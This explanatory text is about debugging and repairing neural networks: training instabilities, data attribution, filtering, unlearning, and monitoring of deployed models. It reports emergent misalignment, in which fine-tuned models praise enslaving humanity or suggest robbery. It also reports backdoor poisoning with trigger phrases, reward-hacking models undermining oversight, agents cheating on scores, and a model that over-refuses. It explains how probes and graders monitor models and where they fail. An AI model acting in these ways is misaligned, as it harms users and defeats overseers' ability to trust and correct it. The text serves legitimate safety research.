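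A law that predicts the average loss does not determine particular behaviours, because each one contributes so little to the average. Suppose one token in a million is the number in a drug dose, and the model's probability for the right number drops from 90% to 1%. The loss on that token rises from about 0.1 to 4.6, but the average rises by only 0.0000045, which is too small for a developer to see in a loss curve.

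Some behaviours improve suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. If an answer needs ten correct tokens in a row and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, the whole answer is right about 11% of the time. At 95% per token, that rises to about 60%, and at 99% to about 90%. In practice the probabilities differ between tokens and depend on one another, so developers can rarely rely on this calculation for forecasts.

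A company may cancel a project with promising early results because nobody can predict how well the finished system will work. This happened in one of the seven industrial projects that Arpteg and colleagues studied, where a team was building a network to detect automated players in online poker.

### Sudden jumps in the loss

While training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model presented in 2022, Google's engineers saw about 20 loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. According to *COPUS* (2026), they dealt with each one by returning to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) from about 100 steps earlier and skipping the data that had triggered the jump. In a run of 450,000 steps, the length of K2-Horizon's largest, each return would waste about 0.02% of the work. The engineers didn't need to know the cause, just as an administrator doesn't need to know why a server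 froze to restart it.

Their success did not show that the skipped data was bad. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and the optimiser's state (the running averages of past gradients that the training algorithm uses to set each step). Its developers skip the affected update but put the data back at random later in the run. In small models, Chen and colleagues found that skipping the triggering data and restoring the optimiser's state only postponed the next spike. Other developers lower the learning rate, as Meta did with OPT, or wait. *K2-V2* (2025) reports continuing training after a narrow spike but returning to an earlier point in the run after a cluster of wide ones.

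Kimi K2's developers tried to remove a cause. An attention layer decides how much one token draws on another by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query q and a key k:

s = q · k / √d

An attention head gives each token a share of attention proportional to eˢ, where s is the token's score. A token that scores 4 higher than another gets about 55 times the share, and one that leads by 100 leaves the others with practically nothing. In a test run with a smaller model, the highest scores soon passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable. The developers therefore added a rule to the optimiser. When the highest score S in an attention head exceeds 100, the rule multiplies both the weights that produce queries and the weights that produce keys by √(100/S). If S is 400, it halves both sets of weights, and the score falls to 100.

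With this rule, Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The highest scores reached the cap early and fell below it on their own after about 30% of the run. There was no full-size run without the rule for comparison, but the smaller run had shown the fault the rule was meant to prevent.

Attention scores are only one possible cause of failed training. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) finds that corrupted text can also make training fail, and that attention scores then stay much lower than when the learning rate is too high. Developers can therefore use the scores to tell the two causes apart. The chemistry models had spikes that their developers could not trace to any data but stopped by moving a normalisation step and changing an optimiser setting.

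Chen and colleagues traced another kind of failure to rounding. Adding the same amount to every token's output score should not change the probabilities, so scores of 1,002 and 1,001 should give the same result as 2 and 1. But a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds both 1,002 and 1,001 to 1,000, which erases the difference. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, lets all the scores drift together in this way. When the researchers computed the last layer with 16-bit numbers, training went well for a long time and then collapsed. With 32-bit numbers, it stayed stable for as long as they tested. PaLM's engineers had already found that it helped to add a penalty for very large scores to the loss, and Chen and colleagues showed that this penalty also keeps the rounding error small. This is close to ordinary debugging, because developers know what causes the failure and how, and can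 repair it by changing only one layer's arithmetic. However, the models were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the researchers set high learning rates to provoke the failures.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the mechanism behind spikes in the largest training runs as an open problem. According to *K2-Horizon*, the developers of its largest model also rolled training back after spikes, so this part of the 2022 remedy is still in use.

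### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

The slogan that Arpteg and colleagues repeated describes what happens when training fits all the weights together. Suppose a model estimates house prices, in thousands of pounds, as twice the floor area in square metres plus 20 for each room. Nearly every house in the data has one room per 20 square metres. If the developer removes the number of rooms as an input and retrains the model, training raises the weight on floor area from 2 to 3, though the developer didn't change that weight by hand. The estimate for a 100-square-metre house with five rooms stays at 300, but the estimate for a loft of the same size with one room rises from 220 to 300.

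Hyperparameters depend on one another too. *COPUS* describes spikes that follow an increase in the batch size. The learning rate rises with the batch, but the optimiser's running averages still reflect the old, smaller batches, so the next few steps are too large. Similarly, the effect of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, depends on two other settings. *K2-Horizon* measures how long earlier weights keep their influence, as a fraction of the whole run, by

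τ = 1/(ηλT)

where λ is the weight decay and T the number of steps. For the 32-billion-parameter model, η is 0.00015, λ is 0.06 and T is 1.1 million, which gives about a tenth of the run. A developer who doubles T and wants the same fraction has to halve λ or η.

The slogan exaggerates if taken literally, because developers can know some of these dependencies and allow for them, as the formula for τ shows. But they can rarely foresee which individual answers will change, and that is what matters when they want to repair a particular answer. Arpteg and colleagues concluded that teams should review changes to a model's configuration as carefully as changes to code, and perhaps test them in the same way.

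### What developers change when a network fails

Islam, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks*, collected 667 repairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and the code-sharing site GitHub. Many had little to do with what a network had learned. On Stack Overflow, the most common repair (18.8%) changed the shape of the input data. One developer had supplied an image as 32 × 32 × 3 numbers when the network expected 1 × 3 × 32 × 32. On GitHub, the most common repair (17.6%) adapted code to a new version of a software library. Developers changed the connections between parts of the network in 17.8% of Stack Overflow repairs and 14.1% of GitHub repairs, and changed the loss function in 6.2% and 3.7%. They replaced the optimiser in fewer than 1% of cases.

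Most of these faults have a specific location, and an engineer can find them with conventional methods. The fifth step of the argument misses them because it leaves out ordinary code. But the sample over-represents such faults, because people ask for help when a program crashes. It is much weaker evidence about networks that run without crashing but give wrong answers. Of 100 repairs that the researchers chose at random from Stack Overflow, 29 introduced a new bug, and more than half of the new bugs caused crashes.

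In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) asked people how they keep networks working. They had completed only four interviews, all with academic researchers, so the answers are examples of practice and can't show how common it is. The interviewees blamed malformed input more often than the model, and they checked the shapes of their data by hand. When training was unstable, they adjusted learning rates, starting weights and the penalties that keep weights small. One had improved a model's poor accuracy on names associated with a particular ethnicity by finding more examples. The interviewees plotted losses and compared runs with commercial tools, which helped them notice problems but not find the causes. Some fell back on print statements, which display a program's values as it runs.

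*Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), an overview by the research group behind the repair study, explains that symptoms help so little because one symptom can have several causes. A loss that does not fall, for example, may come from a bad learning rate, a layer that has stopped passing signals, wrongly scaled data or an unsuitable loss function. The group has built tools that monitor the values passing between layers during training. One, DeepDiagnosis, checks for eight kinds of error and suggests a repair for each. These tools address failures of training, where a faulty run looks recognisably different from a healthy one, but there is no such difference when a model has learned a wrong fact, such as which club a footballer plays for.

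### Networks built to be readable

An architecture can also make a network easier to inspect. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe language models they trained at OpenAI by setting most weights to zero after each update, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations, so training is less likely to spread a feature widely.

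The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest group of parts that could still do it, with everything else held at its average value. These groups were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and an attention head copied that record to the end. The complete mechanism had nine connections.

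Understanding another mechanism let the researchers predict a failure. To determine how many brackets should close a list, the model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers expected this average to become too weak in a long list, causing the model to close a nested list with one bracket too few. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Programmers find bugs this way when they read code and notice a case its author overlooked.

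A researcher needed about a day to interpret each of the three mechanisms studied closely, and the more complex ones still contained neurons with several functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. The first step of the argument, that behaviour does not reside in particular weights, therefore applies to networks trained in the usual way but not to every network that can learn.

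Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

Gao and colleagues suggest using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with small networks translating between their layers, and changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string. When they translated this change into the ordinary model, it became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, worked less well. They propose training such a sparse model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as refusing requests, because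 explaining everything a leading model does would take too much computation.

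## Changing the training data

Karpathy compared a network's dataset to source code, so changing the data is the closest a developer comes to rewriting the program. Suppose the medical chatbot from the section on testing still gets a tenth of its questions about infants wrong. Its developer can look for the training documents that led to the errors (attribution), then train a new model without them (filtering). She can also fine-tune the existing model on correct answers about infants, or train it to lose something it has learned (unlearning). A host can usually do only the fine-tuning and the unlearning, because it lacks the original training data.

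### Finding the data behind an answer

A dataset of trillions of words is too large for anyone to read in search of the documents responsible for a network's answer. The direct way to test one document's influence is to remove it, retrain the network and see whether the answer changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this the gold standard, but calculating every document's influence exactly would require a separate training run for each one.

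An influence function estimates the result without retraining. It gives the rate at which an output F would change if one training example z had counted for slightly more in the loss:

influence of z on F = −∇F · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) and ∇F are the gradients, with respect to the weights, of the loss on the example and of the output. The Hessian matrix H describes the curvature of the average loss over all the examples. The formula calculates how far the output would move from the direction in which the example pushes the weights and how strongly the rest of the data counteracts that push. Removing one of n examples changes F by about −1/n times that example's influence.

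The simplest case is a model that outputs a single weight, w, for every input. Training it on the values 1, 2 and 6 with squared error sets w to their average, 3. The gradient of the loss on the 6 is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6, the curvature is 2 and ∇F is 1, so the influence of the 6 is 3. Removing it from the three examples should therefore lower the output by 3/3 = 1, to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The estimate is poor because the 6 was a third of the data. If it had been one of 1,000 examples, the estimated change would have been within about 0.1% of the true change.

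Applying the formula to language models raises other difficulties. For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that the loss has reached its minimum, but developers stop training before it does. Another difficulty is that documents repeat one another. If 500 web pages give the same wrong dose, removing any one of them hardly changes the model's answer, so each page gets a low score even though together they caused the error. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) confirms that redundancy lowers the performance of attribution methods.

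To check the estimates, researchers train many versions of a model on random subsets of the data and test whether the influence scores predict which versions will do better on a given text. The usual measure, the linear datamodeling score, is a rank correlation. It is 1 if the scores rank the versions perfectly and about 0 if they do no better than chance. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 versions, each trained on half of the text. It also removes the highest-scoring passages and retrains to see what changes. But the model is GPT-2, and each run starts from its published weights and makes only three passes over a small collection of text. Nobody can afford a hundred training runs of a leading commercial model, so this kind of check is limited to models far smaller than those most operators use.

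The estimates may also be unreliable for language models in general. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data. It also describes an attempt to change models' behaviour by altering their most influential training examples, which reliably worked as intended only for models that process images. Influence scores can give a developer a shortlist of documents to read, but she has to retrain the model to find out whether removing them repairs the fault.

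### Leaving text out before training

Developers can filter training data without attribution if they already know which subject to exclude. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full dataset and others on filtered versions.

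A language model extracted technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents. Any training document with two or more of these terms counted as suspect, and this check cleared about 92% of the data. The strictest filter removed every suspect document. In the last stage of training, a milder filter used a small classifier to restore harmless documents, so it removed about 5% of that stage's documents instead of 9%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

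It was hard to measure the filtered models' ignorance, because always choosing the longest of the four possible answers scores 46% on the standard test. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the possible answers side by side. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on general knowledge and common sense showed no overall decline.

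The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is still little in absolute terms, since each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good data than computing power.

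Filtering failed in other ways. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well, so a model with a search engine could recover much of what the filter had removed. Adding documents with deliberately false biology often raised the models' scores instead of lowering them. Other teams found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies, which a model can show without special knowledge. If they are right, filtering might remove a wrong dosing rule but would do little about flattery. The evidence so far comes from modestly sized models without chatbot training, and the strict filter removed so much text that it may have had effects the tests missed.

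A filter also has to be extremely thorough if somebody is planting documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to make models write gibberish after a trigger phrase, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. For the largest model, those documents made up about one in 620,000 training tokens. A hundred documents were too few. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour.

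### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Training a new model is expensive, so developers would like to remove knowledge from the one they have. Unlearning methods usually fine-tune the model to do badly on the unwanted subject while keeping its behaviour on other text the same. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest, trains small sets of added weights until the activations on unwanted text are perpendicular to what they were before. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, it did about as well on direct questions as filtering the training data, and it also stopped models from using dangerous passages in the prompt. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text that they had not selected for biology. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer can consistently undo earlier unlearning methods.

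One explanation, from 2023, is that fine-tuning usually leaves a capability in place and adds a thin "wrapper" that hides it. An example with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's output is a × b, where a = 4 stands for knowledge built up over long training and b = 1 for the connection that carries it to the output. The output is 4, and unlearning should make it 0. With squared error, the gradient is 8 for a and 32 for b, because each weight's gradient depends on the size of the other. Gradient descent therefore changes b much faster than a. If the steps are small, a² − b² stays at 15, so training ends with b = 0 and a ≈ 3.87. The output is then 0, as the developer wanted, but the model keeps nearly all the knowledge stored in a.

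Further training only has to raise b to about 1 to bring the answer back, and the gradient on b starts at about 31. In a model that never learned the fact, both weights might be 0.01, and their gradients would start at 0.08, nearly 400 times smaller. A real network has far more than two weights, but the example fits the difference between unlearned and filtered models. It also fits the earlier finding that an edited fact can resurface when a question comes in another format.

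A tester can't tell from a model's answers whether it has lost a piece of knowledge or only stopped expressing it. To find out, the tester has to fine-tune the model a little and see how quickly the knowledge returns.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also teach a model much more than its developer intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the published article, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave none. For example, the fine-tuned model said that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent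 misalignment. Nature Asia reports that they also found it in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

A control experiment tested whether the insecure code itself caused the broad misalignment. In its training examples, the users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, and the model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. This suggested that the misalignment came from what the answers implied about whoever was giving them, because providing insecure code for a lesson does not imply bad intent.

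Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the work in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the subjects, but not after fine-tuning on correct ones. One version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because people who check data are more likely to miss them.

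The effect also appeared in models without safety training and in o3-mini, a reasoning model rewarded for wrong answers. It was weaker with more natural data. When a model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight, but not broadly malicious. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six small models on an even mix of bad advice and ordinary conversations. Only one became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%.

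### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder. They compared the activity of its 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, then steered the model with those that had become more active. Ten of these features strongly affected misalignment. One, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. References to a "bad boy" persona also appeared in the chains of thought of some of the reasoning models.

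On this account, a model is exposed to many kinds of character during its original training, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of these characters. They found similar features in four open-weight models, and steering a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers in aligned models to up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with those features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

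Steering shows that these directions can cause misalignment, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning works mainly through them, or explain why training favours a general change of character over the narrow rule "write insecure code when asked for code". In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules, hoping to find the narrow rule. None of their runs kept the model better aligned on other subjects while learning the training examples equally well. The damage varied from question to question, and activations recorded before the fine-tuning could predict some of that variation, so developers may eventually be able to foresee some side effects.

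### Remedies that leave a trigger

Simple changes to the training data seemed to repair this kind of misalignment. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmless examples. Others mixed harmless examples into the training data from the start. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, then omits that instruction when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) used the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and greatly reduced broad misalignment in several settings. The idea is that training changes the model's character less when the instruction already accounts for the bad answers.

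Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that all three remedies can hide the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked the usual unrelated questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as Python text.

| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, Python format |
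|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A model trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers when the format resembled the training examples. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

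Adding harmless examples afterwards had the same weakness. Models trained on insecure code still misbehaved after 10,000 of them when the prompt hinted at code. The repair with 200 examples is consistent with this, because Wang and colleagues tested it with ordinary questions. Even the "teaching purposes" control examples made GPT-4.1 significantly misaligned when Dubiński and colleagues trained it on them and used similar wording in the test questions.

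After inoculation, the training instruction could bring the behaviour back, and so could harmless instructions with a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when it produces activations closer to those of the inoculation instruction. This could help testers choose which prompts to try. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the treatment at an earlier stage of training, which cut broad misalignment from 41% to 17%, about as much as inoculation prompting did.

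The remedies still have value because they often removed misalignment from ordinary conversations and made it less frequent even when a trigger was present. Less misalignment remained after inoculation when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning. But Dubiński and colleagues note that bad examples in real training data are nearly always diluted with good ones, a situation that produced hidden triggers in their experiments.

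### Repairing a failure by further training

There is good evidence that further training can reduce a chosen failure without obvious harm elsewhere. Much of it comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, which Anthropic published in August 2026. In the study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including deception, flattery, unsupported claims and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train a small open model with 2–7 billion parameters. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes on one processor.

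Three to five tests measured each failure. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement an attempt had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test. It is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by fixing one test alone.

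The agents proposed 1,601 methods. In 56% of them, the main step was ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. Another 28% used preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Most methods also included a way to keep the model close to its original behaviour, such as a penalty for drifting from it. The rules barred the agents from copying answers from a stronger model, so they usually built their examples from the small model's own outputs.

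To check for side effects, the researchers tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method if the resulting model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. Because each test had only 200 or 300 questions, this check can detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning models passed, even though instruction-following got worse in every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that abilities are unchanged.

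For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary, although the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Using several tests was essential. When the agents worked on prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model processes) with only one test to improve on, they closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, the resulting model closed 2% of the gap on one and did worse than before on the other.

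Chen and colleagues also tested whether the improvements came from better data. For flattery, agents that could choose any data but had to use plain fine-tuning closed at most 4.5% of the gap. Agents that could also train the model to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself closed 18.7%, and unrestricted agents closed 26.4%. The training objective therefore mattered more than the data, at least for one failure in one small model, with a single run of each kind. Changing the data gave more favorable results in a different experiment, where Claude Sonnet 5 could change only the training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, that version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

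Anthropic has an interest in these results because it ran the study and its models proposed the methods, reviewed the code and scored the conversations in the final audits. Agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but none of those attempts were included in the reported results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an earlier Anthropic project, also reported automated fixes for flattery, political bias and vulnerability to disguised requests. Both sets of results would be more convincing if an outside group reproduced them.

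### How far the effects reach

The sixth step of the argument is that every change acts on the whole network and none guarantees the repair of a particular fault. The experiments with data support the second claim. The agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, which lowered the rate of deceptive answers but left some, and nobody could have predicted which ones would remain. Filtering comes closest to guaranteeing that a network lacks a particular piece of knowledge, but it fails as soon as somebody supplies the missing text.

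Broad effects can also be beneficial. Chen and colleagues also ran their agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, scoring ten kinds of harm at once. Of 340 attempts, 116 improved all ten, and reducing one kind rarely made another much worse. The drawback was that the model became less willing to help. The highest-scoring attempt got 48.0, but its model refused too many harmless requests. The best attempt without this problem got 21.6. The researchers noticed the refusals because they had decided in advance to measure them.

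Training data therefore has a strong effect on a model, but developers find it hard to limit that effect to the behaviour they want to change. After fine-tuning, they need to test the model on unrelated subjects, then repeat those tests with prompts that share the format and vocabulary of the training examples. For example, a developer who has added 2,000 corrected answers about infants, all laid out as hospital forms, should also use the same form to ask about adults and about subjects other than medicine.

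## Monitoring and constraining a network in service

A team that runs an online service usually monitors how many requests arrive, how long each one takes, how many end in an error and how much of the machines' capacity is in use. When one of these numbers crosses a limit, the monitoring software alerts an engineer. This works well for crashes and overloads, but it doesn't detect wrong answers. If a medical chatbot gives the wrong dose for an infant, it can respond as quickly as usual, the server records a success, and all of these numbers stay normal.

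Conventional programs can fail silently too. The online shop raised no error when it charged for delivery on £50 baskets, and the engineer heard about the fault from a customer. But once she knew the rule, she could have added a check that compares every order's total with its delivery charge. Nobody can write such a check for most of what a language model produces, because there is no stored right answer to compare it with. Operators have to rely on indirect signs, or on people and models that evaluate a sample of the answers.

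### Drift in the inputs

Operators can monitor users' requests most easily, because they can count them without judging any answers. In the earlier example, 1% of the chatbot's requests concerned infants and it got a tenth of those wrong, which made its overall error rate 0.1%. If a children's hospital starts using the chatbot and infants rise to 20% of requests, the error rate rises to 2%, even though the weights have not changed. Engineers call such a change in the inputs drift.

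One common measure sorts requests into categories and compares each category's share in a reference period, p, with its share now, q:

drift = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The score is zero if no share has changed. For the children's hospital it is about 0.61, and a rule of thumb from credit scoring treats anything above 0.25 as a large change. But if infants rise only from 1% of requests to 3%, the score is about 0.02, too low to set off an alarm even though the error rate has tripled. The formula doesn't account for how badly the model handles each category. An operator who already knows that the model handles infants badly would do better to count them separately.

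Operators also can't tell from input drift that the world has changed. After Lionel Messi moved to Inter Miami, people asked about his club in the same words as before, but older models kept giving their old answer, which was now wrong.

### Graded samples and users' reports

An operator can measure errors directly by having someone grade a random sample of real conversations. The sample comes from actual use, so it avoids one weakness of testing before release. But graders reject some answers even when nothing unusual has happened, so the operator can detect a new fault this way only if it raises the rejection rate noticeably above its usual level.

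Suppose graders normally reject 5% of answers, and a new fault raises this to 25% for the requests it affects. The operator needs a sample large enough that the overall rise, d, is twice the typical random error. That takes about

n = 4p(1 − p)/d²

answers, where p is the normal share of rejections. If the fault affects 16% of requests, rejections rise from 5% to 8.2%, and about 190 answers are enough. If it affects 0.8%, they rise only to 5.16%, and the operator needs about 74,000. At a minute each, one person would need more than 150 working days to grade them.

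A language model can grade answers much more cheaply, but then its own mistakes matter. Suppose it rejects 80% of wrong answers and also 3% of right ones. If 1% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, the grader rejects about 3.8%, and most of those are right. The operator can correct for this:

error rate = (share rejected − 3%) / (80% − 3%)

This gives the correct figure, 1%. But if an update makes the grader slightly stricter, so that it rejects 3.5% of right answers, the same calculation gives 1.6%. Errors would seem to have risen by more than half even though the chatbot hadn't changed. Someone therefore has to keep checking the grader against answers that experts have already marked.

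User reports are easy to collect and can come from any conversation, but they mostly concern faults that users can recognise. People notice a Thai word in an English sentence, but someone who asks for a drug's dose because she doesn't know it is unlikely to notice a wrong answer.

### Three faults in the service around Claude

In August 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made its model Claude give worse answers, and the company took weeks to find them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the incident in unusual detail.

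The first fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming option to process much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how the servers shared their work increased the number of misrouted requests, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. During this period, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because later messages in a conversation tended to go where the first had gone.

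The second fault began on 25 August, when engineers misconfigured one type of processor. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so the model put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious syntax errors in code.

The third fault's history began in December 2024, when the engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates with random sampling off. Some of the arithmetic used 16-bit numbers and some used 32-bit numbers, so two parts of the calculation could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove this mismatch and took out the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate routine for finding the highest probabilities. For certain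 batch sizes and models, this routine sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after the routine, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

Users noticed the decline first and began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports apart from the usual complaints until late in the month. The company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read, so they couldn't always examine the ones that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the change made to the servers that day. In the sampling example, which uses the same two percentages, detecting a fault that affects 0.8% of requests requires a sample 400 times as large as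 detecting one that affects 16%.

Once the engineers knew where to look, conventional debugging worked. They corrected the routing, reversed the wrong setting, and replaced the approximate routine with an exact but slightly less efficient one. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), lists it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared. The company has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

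None of these faults was in the weights, so we learn little from the case about whether anyone can trace or repair what a network has learned. It is still relevant to an operator trying to explain a run of bad answers, because the faults made the model seem worse. Anthropic had to deny that it lowers quality when demand is high. A sensible early test is to send the same prompts to a copy of the model on a known good server, since a difference between the two sets of answers would suggest a fault in the service rather than the weights.

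### Probes on activations

Developers and hosts can also monitor the network with a probe, which is a weighted sum of its activations. Probes of this kind detected harmful requests better than autoencoder features did. The monitoring software computes the sum as the network runs and raises an alarm when the sum passes a chosen threshold.

Probes also add very little computation. A probe on a layer with 8,192 activations needs about 16,000 operations per token. The 70-billion-parameter model from the section on tracing needs 1.4 × 10¹¹, so the probe adds about one part in 8.5 million. Having a separate 7-billion-parameter model read the same text would add about 10%.

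False alarms are the main burden of using a probe. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 90 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. With a higher threshold, the probe would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful requests.

Operators can avoid this problem by using the probe only to choose which requests a more expensive monitor checks. If the 7-billion-parameter model checks only the flagged requests, it adds about 0.1% to the cost instead of 10%. If it detects 95% of the harmful requests that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, which a few people could check. This calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both might wrongly flag a harmless question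 about poisons.

A probe can find only information that the activations contain. The activations may well show that a conversation concerns a child or a weapon. But if a model has learned a wrong dose as correct, its activations may contain nothing that marks the answer as an error. Retraining can also change what the activations mean, so the operator has to retest the probe after every update and may need to refit it.

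### Logs of actions

Many models now act as agents, using tools to send messages, edit files or run code. Ordinary software carries out these actions and can log each one with its time and details. This log is more reliable than the model's written reasoning or its own summary of what it did, and an operator can apply simple rules to it, such as an alarm for any message to an address outside the company. The law also requires some operators to keep logs.

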